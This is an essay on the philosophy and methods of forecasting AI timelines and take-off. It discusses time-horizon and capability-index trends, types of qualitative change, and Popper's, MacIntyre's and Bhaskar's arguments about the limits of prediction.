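# Forecasting AI timelines and take-off after qualitative, unanticipated change

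## AI forecasts and the kinds of change that upset them

AI forecasting means predicting when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how quickly they will improve after that. Policymakers, investors and laboratory leaders rely on these forecasts. Most forecasts are based on past progress, which is a guide to the future only if the process behind it stays roughly the same. In AI it may not, because new training methods appear, existing tests stop being useful for measuring progress, and AI systems have begun to contribute to AI research.

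### Timelines and take-off

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, given as a date or a probability distribution over dates. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review of forecasting methods, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters use different thresholds, and the choice matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is reasonable, because automating a job takes deployment as well as ability, but Sarma and colleagues also treat it as an example of how a survey's framing affects its answers.

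Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and take-off speed is how quickly that happens. Definitions of speed also differ, so two people can expect the same events and disagree about whether to call them slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that slow take-off would be extraordinarily quick by any historical standard.

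### How forecasters reach a number

The simplest method is to extend a trend. A forecaster measures a quantity over several years, fits a curve and uses it to predict later values, without explaining what causes the growth. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this a non-causal model and give Moore's law, the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a successful example.

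A causal model predicts the outcome of a process by combining estimates of its parts. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model uses the brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, then projects when developers will have that much. This method makes assumptions explicit, but some of the inputs are uncertain by several powers of ten, and modest changes to them shift the forecast by decades.

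Other forecasters use base rates. They collect past cases that resemble the present one, known as a reference class, and look at how often or how soon the event happened in them. The weak point is the choice of cases. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely defend this choice beyond saying that the cases look alike.

Finally, forecasters can draw on expert judgement. Researchers collect it through surveys, and platforms such as Metaculus pool it from many volunteers. Experts can weigh considerations that nobody has managed to model. However, no expert had a track record on AGI when Sarma and colleagues wrote, because no forecast of it had yet come due.

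Many forecasts combine these methods. A causal model of computing power usually has an extended trend inside it, and someone's judgement sets the inputs.

Sarma and colleagues grade forecasting signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by whether they have predicted anything correctly. They rate trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, and specific dates as weak. Language models drafted most of the review, with the human authors directing and checking, and it synthesises existing work without testing any method afresh. Its most relevant point here is that trend extension assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

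### Two yardsticks

Anyone who extends a trend needs something to measure. One common choice is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

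p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the curve passes through one half. That h is the 50% time horizon.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. On tasks it can do, a system with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person, but it cannot do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from capable people who are new to the task, and who are therefore more like newly hired contractors than people who know the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable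 work.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each AI model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The index puts the 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview on one scale. When the same models have been tested on several benchmarks, their results show which benchmarks are harder, and a model gets a higher score by doing well on the hard ones.

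Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only comparisons between models are meaningful. A ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures need not rise at a constant rate with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held, linear growth in the index would mean exponential growth in the time horizon, so a forecaster who describes progress as "steady" has to specify the scale.

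### Four kinds of change

Sometimes only the rate of progress changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings, which is more than four years at the slower pace and about two and a half at the faster one. A forecaster who missed the change would get the date badly wrong, but would still be right about which quantity was growing and the shape of its curve.

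A new mechanism can also begin to drive progress. Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems take it over, each generation will help build the next. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on software because developers can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. A trend line fitted to the work of human researchers gives little information about how fast AI-driven research would advance.

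It can be hard to tell a change of rate from a change of mechanism. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. On that reading, a new method sped up progress only temporarily. A forecaster who thinks the faster pace will last will predict much earlier dates from the same data.

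In other cases, the measure stops meaning what it did before. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a model could keep improving while its published time horizon gave little indication of how much. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for existing models shifted even though the models had not changed, mainly because of the different tasks and random noise. A worse problem for benchmarks is that their answers leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on a well-known exam-style benchmark 57% of the time. This suggests that it may have seen the questions in training, in which case a high score would partly measure memory.

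The last kind of change is the appearance of a possibility that no one had described. Examples are hard to confirm because a forgotten paper may have described the possibility earlier. A plausible example, seen from the 1950s, is a single program that learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text and can then write code and pass professional examinations. The early forecasts that Sarma and colleagues review include nothing like this and focus instead on imitating human conversation or matching the brain's computing power. A forecaster in that position has not conceived of the possibility, which is different from being unsure whether it will happen. The literature on decision-making calls this state unawareness.

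A change is qualitative if it alters which mechanisms drive a process or which concepts describe it, and not just the quantities involved. A faster doubling time does not qualify by itself, though it may be the first symptom of a change that does. AI systems taking over AI research would qualify. So would a previously undescribed possibility that came to shape events, because explaining what had happened would require a new concept. The failure of a measure may or may not be qualitative. If METR's time horizon fails only because the tasks are too short, writing longer ones would restore its meaning. But the measure depends on how long a skilled person needs to finish a task, so the concept no longer applies to tasks that no person can finish, and adding more tasks would not fix this.

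Even a large surprise to one forecaster does not show that nobody could have anticipated the change. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides an example. It studies how long a task a model can manage without writing out intermediate steps of reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had given a median forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and had estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested within months, had a horizon somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated their tests. Still, the researchers had already named and forecast this quantity, and a steeper curve would have covered the result. To show that a change was impossible to anticipate, one would have to argue that no forecaster could have anticipated it,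 given all the evidence and ideas of the time.

### What a forecast asserts

How much a change upsets a forecast depends on what the forecast claims. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including many that name no date. A conditional statement, "If X happens, then so will Y", is a narrower prediction. A claim of impossibility is also a prediction. For example, the law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. In each case, someone who believes the statement expects a different future from someone who does not.

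Forecasts that name a single date are the most vulnerable, because any change of pace can falsify them. One example is the prediction, which Armstrong and colleagues trace to Alan Turing, that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2000. A probability distribution is harder to falsify. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, gave AGI or a comparably transformative AI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median date around 2043. No single outcome would refute that forecast outright. But its probabilities have to add up to one, and it is not obvious how much probability to give outcomes the team had never thought of.

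A forecaster can instead predict a rate, for example that the time horizon doubles every seven months. This doesn't commit the forecaster to a particular milestone, but it requires the measure to keep the same meaning throughout the forecast period.

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met, and most forecasts of take-off have this form. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to suppose that machines of roughly human level already existed, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Their answers still apply if human-level AI arrives decades late, but if it arrives by a route the experts had not pictured, their reasons for those answers may no longer apply, even though the condition has been met.

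An exclusion is a claim that rules something out. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models which generate text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. Some exclusions rule out much less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His argument still allows for a program that beats every human being in every situation a human being will ever encounter.

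Whether any of these statements can remain justified after a qualitative change depends on the standard of justification. The strictest standard, deduction, requires a prediction to follow logically from general laws and a statement of present conditions. A looser one requires only that the evidence make the forecast more reasonable than its rivals. Even the looser standard may be hard to apply, because Sarma and colleagues allow that AI forecasting could be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners do not agree on what counts as evidence and more data may not settle their disputes.

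Can anyone justify a forecast about AI that spans a qualitative change nobody foresaw? If so, can they justify dates, probabilities and rates, or only claims about what would happen under certain conditions and what can be ruled out?

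## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The best-known argument that nobody can justify such a forecast comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the view that the social sciences can predict the course of history by discovering the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was his main example, because Marxists claimed to know from the laws of economics that socialism would replace capitalism. Popper thought that nobody could know this, however good the evidence, for "strictly logical" reasons.

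### Popper's argument

The argument takes up five short statements in the book's preface. Vaden Masrani quotes them in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against long-range forecasting. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
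3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of historical development that predicts history in the way that theoretical physics predicts physical events.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

The first statement is hard to deny. Popper points out that even someone who thinks ideas are only by-products of material conditions has to accept it. Failed forecasts also support it. One of Masrani's examples is *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famine in the 1970s. Its critics observed that the prediction assumed endless exponential population growth and no technological or social progress.

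Peter Urbach asked in a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. In this one, it is not clear that the third statement follows from the second, because something unpredictable can influence history without affecting every part of it. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the content of twentieth-century physics, but they could have predicted that people in 2000 would still eat, trade and quarrel over land. The conclusion follows only for events that depend on what the new knowledge turns out to be.

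Popper accepted this limit. Immediately after the five statements, he says that the argument covers historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists and others can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. This limit leaves more room for forecasting birth rates than for forecasting AI. Most questions about AI progress fall within the argument's scope, because that progress consists largely of people finding out how to do things they could not do before.

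### Why a predictor cannot predict itself

Popper's short defence of the second statement is that if knowledge grows at all, we cannot know today what we will learn only tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this proves very little, because if "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now by definition. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns students that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This is true of any question a student doesn't know the answer to, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such questions.

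The best reply is that Popper needs only one further fact, that people will keep discovering things they did not expect, and almost everybody believes this. Mises Wire also accepts it as a good bet. But we expect more surprises because there have been so many already, which is an inference from a long historical trend. If Popper relies on that inference, he can no longer say that his argument is purely logical, or that all forecasts based on historical trends are worthless.

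Popper also made a more technical argument in a two-part 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, that no predictor can predict all of its own future results. According to Takács, who has written on the paradoxes of prediction, Popper derived this from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Masrani notes that Popper credited the technique of his later proof to a personal communication from Alan Turing.

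Suppose that a computer has to work out by eleven o'clock whether it will print "yes" or "no" at noon, and that its program makes it print the opposite of whatever it predicts. Then no prediction it makes can be correct. Most computers have no such instruction, but if there is no short cut to the noon result, a computer still has to go through every step that leads to it, and it gets the answer no earlier than it would have anyway. In Popper's terms, the prediction has become a retrodiction, a statement about something that has already happened. He applied the same reasoning to a society of scientists who exchange results. Such a society is in effect one large predictor, so it cannot predict its own future state of knowledge.

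Popper's proof is sound, but it shows only that a predictor must fail on some questions about itself, which is less than the second statement claims. Suppose a computer checks every whole number in turn and lists the primes. Before it starts, its programmer can estimate how many primes it will have found when it reaches a given number N, because there are roughly N/ln(N) primes up to that point. For N = 1 billion the formula gives about 48 million, which is about 5% below the true figure of about 51 million. The programmer can make this estimate without knowing which large numbers are prime, because a theorem describes how the primes thin out. Nobody has a comparable theorem about scientific discoveries, so a forecaster of science has to get the regularity from somewhere else. But Popper's proof does not show that this gap in the evidence must remain.

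The proof also leaves room for an outside predictor. A faster computer can run the same program with the same input and produce by eleven the result that the first computer will reach at noon, provided that it does not reveal the result to the first computer. Popper would answer that every human forecaster belongs to human society, so nobody can predict humanity's knowledge from outside. That is correct, but most forecasters predict what other people will do, not what humanity as a whole will know. An engineer who has seen an unpublished result can predict with some confidence what rival laboratories will find next year. Popper would not count this as predicting future knowledge, because somebody already has the knowledge. Over a year or two, though, much AI forecasting may be of this kind, and a few hundred people may already know of a change that later surprises the public.

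### Trends and laws

A forecaster might concede that nobody can predict future discoveries, but still argue that if some measure of progress has risen steadily for decades, the trend can be extended.

Popper's answer depends on the difference between a law and a trend. A law of nature holds everywhere and at all times, while a trend, such as the growth of a population over a century, is a fact about one place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the law of gravitation and little is likely to disturb the comet on its way. Popper thought that human history has no such law. In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, he called the development of a society "a unique historical process", and nobody can test a supposed law of the whole process with only one case.

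Popper thought historicism's central mistake was to treat trends as if they needed no supporting conditions. The historicist, he wrote, "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". This nearly describes the problem that qualitative change poses for AI forecasts.

Popper did not object to trends as such. Someone who can explain a trend by naming the conditions that sustain it can also say what would end it. "If the price of computing power keeps halving every two years, a given training run will cost a thirty-second as much in ten years" is a sound conditional forecast, because it follows by simple arithmetic. The mistake is to drop the "if" and predict the price unconditionally. To apply Popper's distinction, a forecaster has to find out what keeps the trend going and whether it will continue, but the distinction doesn't help estimate how likely that is.

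Conditional forecasts also bear on whether social science can produce knowledge. Alexander Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, shares the logical positivists' view that a claim counts as an advance in knowledge only if it withstands tests of predictive success. By this standard, a social science that could not predict anything would not add to knowledge. A defender of Popper can reply that conditional predictions are testable. For example, an economist can predict that a price ceiling will cause a shortage without claiming to know whether any government will impose one. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar argued that even tests of this kind are rarely available because social systems are open.

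### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) that uses no theory of computation. He imagines two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

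MacIntyre argues that to predict an invention, you have to say what it is. If the invention consists mainly of a new concept, saying what it is requires working out the concept, and by then you have already made the invention. He concludes that the idea of predicting a radical conceptual innovation makes no sense.

This argument is more general than Popper's proof in that it applies to guesses as well as calculations, but it covers only inventions that are mainly conceptual. Mises Wire points out that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a television set. They had only the concept of moving pictures sent over a distance. The wheel is unusual because describing one clearly comes close to explaining how to make it.

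MacIntyre gave three other sources of unpredictability in human affairs. People cannot predict their own decisions before making them, or the events that depend on those decisions. Social life also resembles a game in which each player tries to anticipate the others while remaining hard to read. Finally, trivial accidents can have large effects, as when a commander falls ill on the day of a battle. All three would make forecasting difficult even without new discoveries, and they apply to AI, where a few executives and governments make decisions with one another in mind.

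MacIntyre wanted to challenge the authority of managers and social scientists who claimed to have law-like knowledge of human behaviour. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces this aim back to MacIntyre's time in the British New Left of the late 1950s, whose members rejected the idea that impersonal economic laws determine what people do. But MacIntyre did not think that everything in social life was unpredictable. *After Virtue* also lists statistical regularities that people can rely on without knowing their causes. One is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. This is a forecast about the growth of knowledge, and MacIntyre saw no conflict between it and the story of the wheel.

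### Predicting a discovery without knowing its content

There is no conflict because predicting that somebody will solve a problem is different from predicting the solution. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have said, "Within ten years somebody will find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes twenty." This prediction describes the invention by what it does. The listener could not learn from it how to build a wheel, and a sledge on rollers would also make it true.

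Let S(x) mean that method x solves a certain problem. To predict the content of the discovery, a forecaster has to name a particular x and say that S(x) is true, whereas predicting that the discovery will happen only requires saying that somebody will find some x for which S(x) is true. A forecaster can have good grounds for the second statement without being able to name a candidate for x. Similarly, someone who knows that a chess program has beaten every grandmaster it has played can confidently predict that it will win tomorrow without being able to predict its moves.

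Such a forecast still needs evidence that a solution exists and that people are likely to find it, because some problems have no solution, however much research people do. The human brain is a reason to think that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show that engineers will build one soon.

A defender of Popper can make the better objection that a discovery's consequences usually depend on its content. Suppose a forecaster knows that somebody will find a much more efficient way to train AI systems by 2030. Whether this helps small companies or only the largest ones depends on the method. Many groups could copy it within months if it needs no special hardware, but perhaps only three companies could use it if it needs enormous data centres. Popper's argument therefore applies more strongly to forecasts of a discovery's consequences than to forecasts of whether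 it will occur. This particularly affects take-off forecasts, which usually describe what will follow from discoveries that AI systems have not yet made.

Some large claims about history may avoid the difficulty because they depend very little on what people will come to know. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, maintains that Popper's argument defeats Marx's theory of history but does not apply to that of Oswald Spengler, who believed that civilisations grow and decay much like living things. Someone with a theory of that type can say that a civilisation will decline whatever its scientists discover. The theory may well be false, but Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge doesn't show that it is. A critic would have to compare it with the historical record.

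Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes the stronger claim that nobody can predict future innovations in goods and services, even in principle. This is plausible if it means that nobody can list the products of 2050. Many will meet needs that people do not have yet, so nobody could even describe them by function. The claim is much less plausible for goals that people already have and are spending money to reach. Most AI milestones are such goals. For example, researchers have wanted a machine that can do any intellectual job since the 1950s.

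### Certainty and probability

Popper wanted to show that nobody can derive the future of knowledge from laws and present conditions with the certainty of an astronomical table. A forecaster who puts a probability on AGI arriving by 2030 does not claim to know that it will arrive, or how. The proof about self-predicting machines does not apply to such a forecast, because it concerns exact results. A computer that cannot calculate its own output may still assign sensible odds to the possible outputs.

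But a probability also needs support, and Popper would not have accepted past frequencies as support. He rejected induction, so he denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. In his view, a long record of steady progress gives no positive reason to expect more. Masrani similarly describes the philosophical school that assigns a probability to every belief as "bayesian statistics, minus the data", and argues that expected values make guesses about the distant future look more rigorous than they are.

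This is a more serious challenge to AI forecasting than the proof, but it depends on a more contested premise. Most scientists and nearly all forecasters think that evidence can make a hypothesis more probable. If they are right, Popper's logic does not rule out well-supported probabilities about future knowledge. The objection, if correct, would also apply far beyond AI, since an insurer would have no justification for setting next year's premiums from last year's accidents.

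MacIntyre's argument does limit probabilistic forecasts in one way. A forecaster cannot give separate odds to a possibility that nobody has yet described, and can only reserve some probability for "something else".

### Prophecy and prediction about AI

The physicist David Deutsch helped revive Popper's argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is a prediction, but even a careful forecast of the state of physics in 2100 is a prophecy, because it depends on explanations that nobody has thought of. The vocabulary goes back to Popper, who gave an address called "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences" to a philosophy congress in Amsterdam in 1948. The Marxist writer George Novack, replying to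 that address in *Understanding History*, reports that Popper denied that there is any law of evolution for plants, animals or human beings.

Deutsch thinks that a true artificial general intelligence would have to create new explanations, as people do, and that building one requires a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people do it. Some of his followers infer that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years, are prophecies. On this view, conceding that the dates might be wrong doesn't answer the objection, because the scenario still assumes that the necessary discoveries will come.

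The argument works equally well against anyone who says that the discoveries are certain and anyone who says that they are not coming. If nobody can know what researchers will discover in the next ten years, then nobody can know that they will fail to discover how to build a general intelligence. A follower of Deutsch could answer that current methods lack the essential ingredient, so the burden of proof falls on the optimists. But this is a claim about what language models can do, and people have to settle it by examining those models, not by appealing to Popper's argument.

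Masrani applies the argument to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most morally. Longtermists often treat AI as one of the main dangers to that future. Masrani regards their forecasts as a modern form of historicism and says that Popper "proved it is impossible to predict the future of humanity".

Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had replied to an earlier essay in Masrani's series. He argued that people make useful long-range predictions about the climate, and that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder but not different in kind. In both cases forecasters can project a trend on stated assumptions. For instance, if Moore's law continued, they could work out when a given sum would buy as much computing power as a brain has. Daniel also suggested that Popper's conclusion may hold only for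 a technical sense of "predict", not the sense people use in making decisions. Governments still have to plan for economic and technological development even though nobody can strictly predict it.

Masrani answers that climate science depends on laws. Climate scientists can appeal to the greenhouse effect and to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which governs how much water vapour the air can hold at a given temperature. Forecasters of superintelligence have only trends, such as the growth in computing power, which could stop at any time.

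The contrast is less sharp than Masrani suggests. The temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on the future price of solar panels, batteries and reactors, and therefore on the growth of knowledge. Climate scientists therefore make separate projections for different levels of emissions, so their forecasts are conditional in the same way as Daniel's example about Moore's law. But once the emissions are fixed, they can calculate much of the rest from physics. An AI forecaster who fixes the amount of computing power still faces most of the uncertainty, because there is no law for calculating what a system trained with that much power will be able to do.

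Masrani also qualifies his headline claim. He accepts that people can extrapolate trends, so long as they don't do it "arbitrarily far into the future", and he directs his argument at forecasts about the whole human species. A five-year forecast of AI research is not obviously of this type, yet he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. Popper's argument doesn't support that verdict, because it shows at most that nobody can be certain of the prediction.

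His empirical evidence is better. He quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, as saying there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead. Forecasters' track record could be different for technology. But Tetlock's finding is a stronger reason for caution than any proof about self-predicting machines, because it concerns people making real forecasts with probabilities attached.

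In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Mark Silcox takes up a different part of Popper's work, the distinction between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction. Saying that a typhoon is coming is prophecy, while saying that a shelter must have certain supports to survive a typhoon is technological prediction, because it tells people how to achieve something. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. Silcox places speculation about it on the border between prophecy and technological prediction, because its advocates regard the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

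This is a useful way to divide a take-off forecast. Claims about what engineers would have to build to automate AI research are technological predictions, which other engineers can criticise, while claims about what the resulting machines will discover are much closer to prophecy. Silcox then discusses stories by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling, and concludes that imagining life among superior machines calls for more scepticism about our understanding of history than even Popper allowed. Fiction can show how hard such a life is to imagine, but it has little bearing on how likely the machines are or when they might arrive.

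### What a forecaster could have said in 2023

We can test these distinctions on reasoning models by asking which forecasts made in 2023 would have required knowing how such models work. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Some forecasts could not have been justified in 2023 without already having an important part of the discovery. To state how much a model's accuracy would improve each time it doubled the length of its reasoning, a forecaster would have needed either the experimental results or a theory good enough to replace them. The same is true of forecasting which subjects the model would improve in most.

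Someone in 2023 could, however, have described the method roughly. Google researchers had reported in 2022 that language models solve more problems if a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT. A forecaster could have combined the two ideas and predicted that a company would train models to reason at length. MacIntyre's argument would not have ruled this out, because the prediction required no radically new concept. The forecaster could not have worked out from the concept whether the method would succeed, and in this respect reasoning models are more like television than the wheel.

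Forecasts that named only a result required even less knowledge of future methods. "An AI system will perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026" was a clear statement in 2023, although it did not specify how the system would work. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Samotsvety's AGI forecast of January 2023 also left the method open. The forecasters needed some view of how likely it was that some method would work, but they did not need to know which one.

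A conditional forecast could have said that if companies continued to improve their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, scores on a certain test would rise by a certain amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. With reasoning models, companies found another way to improve their models, so the condition no longer held. This made the forecast less useful but did not refute it.

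Surprisingly, the argument also applies to forecasts that something will not happen. Suppose that a critic in 2023 had carefully studied the mistakes of existing models and predicted that no language model would reliably solve difficult mathematical problems before 2030. This forecast would have assumed that nobody would find a better way to train language models, which no study of existing models could establish. It would come true only if every method failed, including those nobody had thought of yet, whereas a forecast of success needs only one method to work. A negative forecast therefore depends on future knowledge at least as much as a positive one, unless it can be derived from a law, as when physicists rule out perpetual motion machines.

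## The argument that open systems rule out deductive prediction

Roy Bhaskar, the British philosopher who founded critical realism, argued from the nature of society rather than from the nature of knowledge, as Popper had. In *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), he argued that social scientists, like natural scientists, can discover real causes and use them to explain events. But he thought that nobody can deduce a society's future from general laws and present conditions, because societies are open systems.

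### Closed and open systems

In a closed system, an event of one kind always leads to an event of another kind. Physicists can create one by pumping the air out of a glass tube. A coin and a feather dropped inside it then reach the bottom together every time. Özel (2002), in *Closing the Open Systems*, explains that an experimenter has to set a mechanism going, here by releasing the objects, and keep everything else from interfering with it, here by removing the air.

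Outdoors, the feather may drift sideways or even rise. It is now in an open system, where outside influences or internal change prevent the same causes from regularly producing the same events. Economies are open in both ways. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive and inflation usually falls. But the same increase can have a different result if a drought pushes up food prices that month, or if people who have lived through one bout of inflation demand higher wages sooner in the next.

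Bhaskar used experiments to argue that laws of nature are not regularities. *Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity* (McWherter, 2012) sets out his reasoning. If coins and feathers fell together everywhere, nobody would need to drop them in a tube with the air pumped out, so the need for experiments shows that the world outside the laboratory is largely open. Yet scientists use what they learn from the tube to explain how things fall outdoors. Coins and feathers usually don't land together there, so the law of gravity cannot be the statement that they do. It has to describe something that acts on the feather even while the wind carries it upwards.

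The political theorist Alex Callinicos objected that this argument starts from one interpretation of what experimenters do, which others can reject. McWherter replies that it needs only modest premises, such as that scientists start the sequences of events they observe in experiments and learn something about causal laws from them. Chalmers (1988), in *Is Bhaskar's Realism Realistic?*, considered Bhaskar's account of laws the best available but doubted that the case for it was conclusive. AI forecasters don't have to settle this dispute, because economies and research fields are clearly open, whatever laws of nature turn out to be.

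### Why deduction fails

A deductive prediction about an open system needs the further premise that nothing will interfere. Astronomers can nearly justify that premise for a comet, but Bhaskar argued that nobody can justify it for a society, because social systems are not naturally closed to interference and social scientists cannot close them in a laboratory. Historians cannot rerun 1917 without the First World War to see whether Russia would still have had a revolution. Bhaskar concluded that "historicism (in the sense of deductively justified predictability) is untenable".

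The same reasoning applies to a leaf in the wind, so it does not yet show that society is special. Benton (1981), in *Realism and Social Science*, questioned Bhaskar's sharp distinction between the natural and social sciences. Geologists and evolutionary biologists have well-tested theories, even though they cannot rerun the formation of a mountain range or the evolution of mammals.

Bhaskar's next step distinguishes societies from leaves more clearly. People inherit institutions such as money and wage labour, and by taking part in them they either keep them going or change them. Over time this produces "qualitatively new developments", which a theory of the older society cannot be expected to anticipate. Even a theory that covered everything in the labour market of 1950 would have been incomplete, because economists then had no concept of a driver who gets each job from an app. Bhaskar added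 that people often recognise the possibilities in a new development only long afterwards, which is why historians must keep rewriting history.

Popper traced unpredictability to new knowledge. Bhaskar's argument also covers institutions, conflicts and habits that arise without anybody making a discovery. In AI, these might include a new kind of licensing regime, or a labour market in which firms buy most of their office work from AI companies. A forecaster who knew every future research result would still have to predict these social changes.

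A forecaster may still anticipate such a development, as one could have anticipated reasoning models in 2023. Bhaskar's argument shows that surprises are possible even with a good theory of the present, but not how often they will happen.

### What a theory can do instead

Bhaskar thought that social science could still find laws, but that these laws describe tendencies. A tendency is what a mechanism would bring about if nothing interfered, and it can operate even when its usual result does not appear. One of his examples is the tendency for profit rates to become equal across industries. Where profits are high, new firms enter and competition drives profits down. Patents or government protection may keep profits high in one industry for decades, but the tendency still operates and helps explain why firms there spend so much defending their patents.

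Someone who knows a tendency knows which way it pushes and what would have to oppose it to prevent its usual result. This is useful, but to predict the result, one also needs to know how strong the tendency is, how strong the opposing ones are, and whether new ones will arise.

A good theory should also be able to explain a new development after it happens, even if it could not have predicted it. Bhaskar required the theory to do this without strain or special assumptions. For example, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computing power, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Reasoning models fit this easily, because they use more computation both to learn and to work through each answer. The view that progress comes only from training larger models on more text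 would have needed an extra assumption to explain them.

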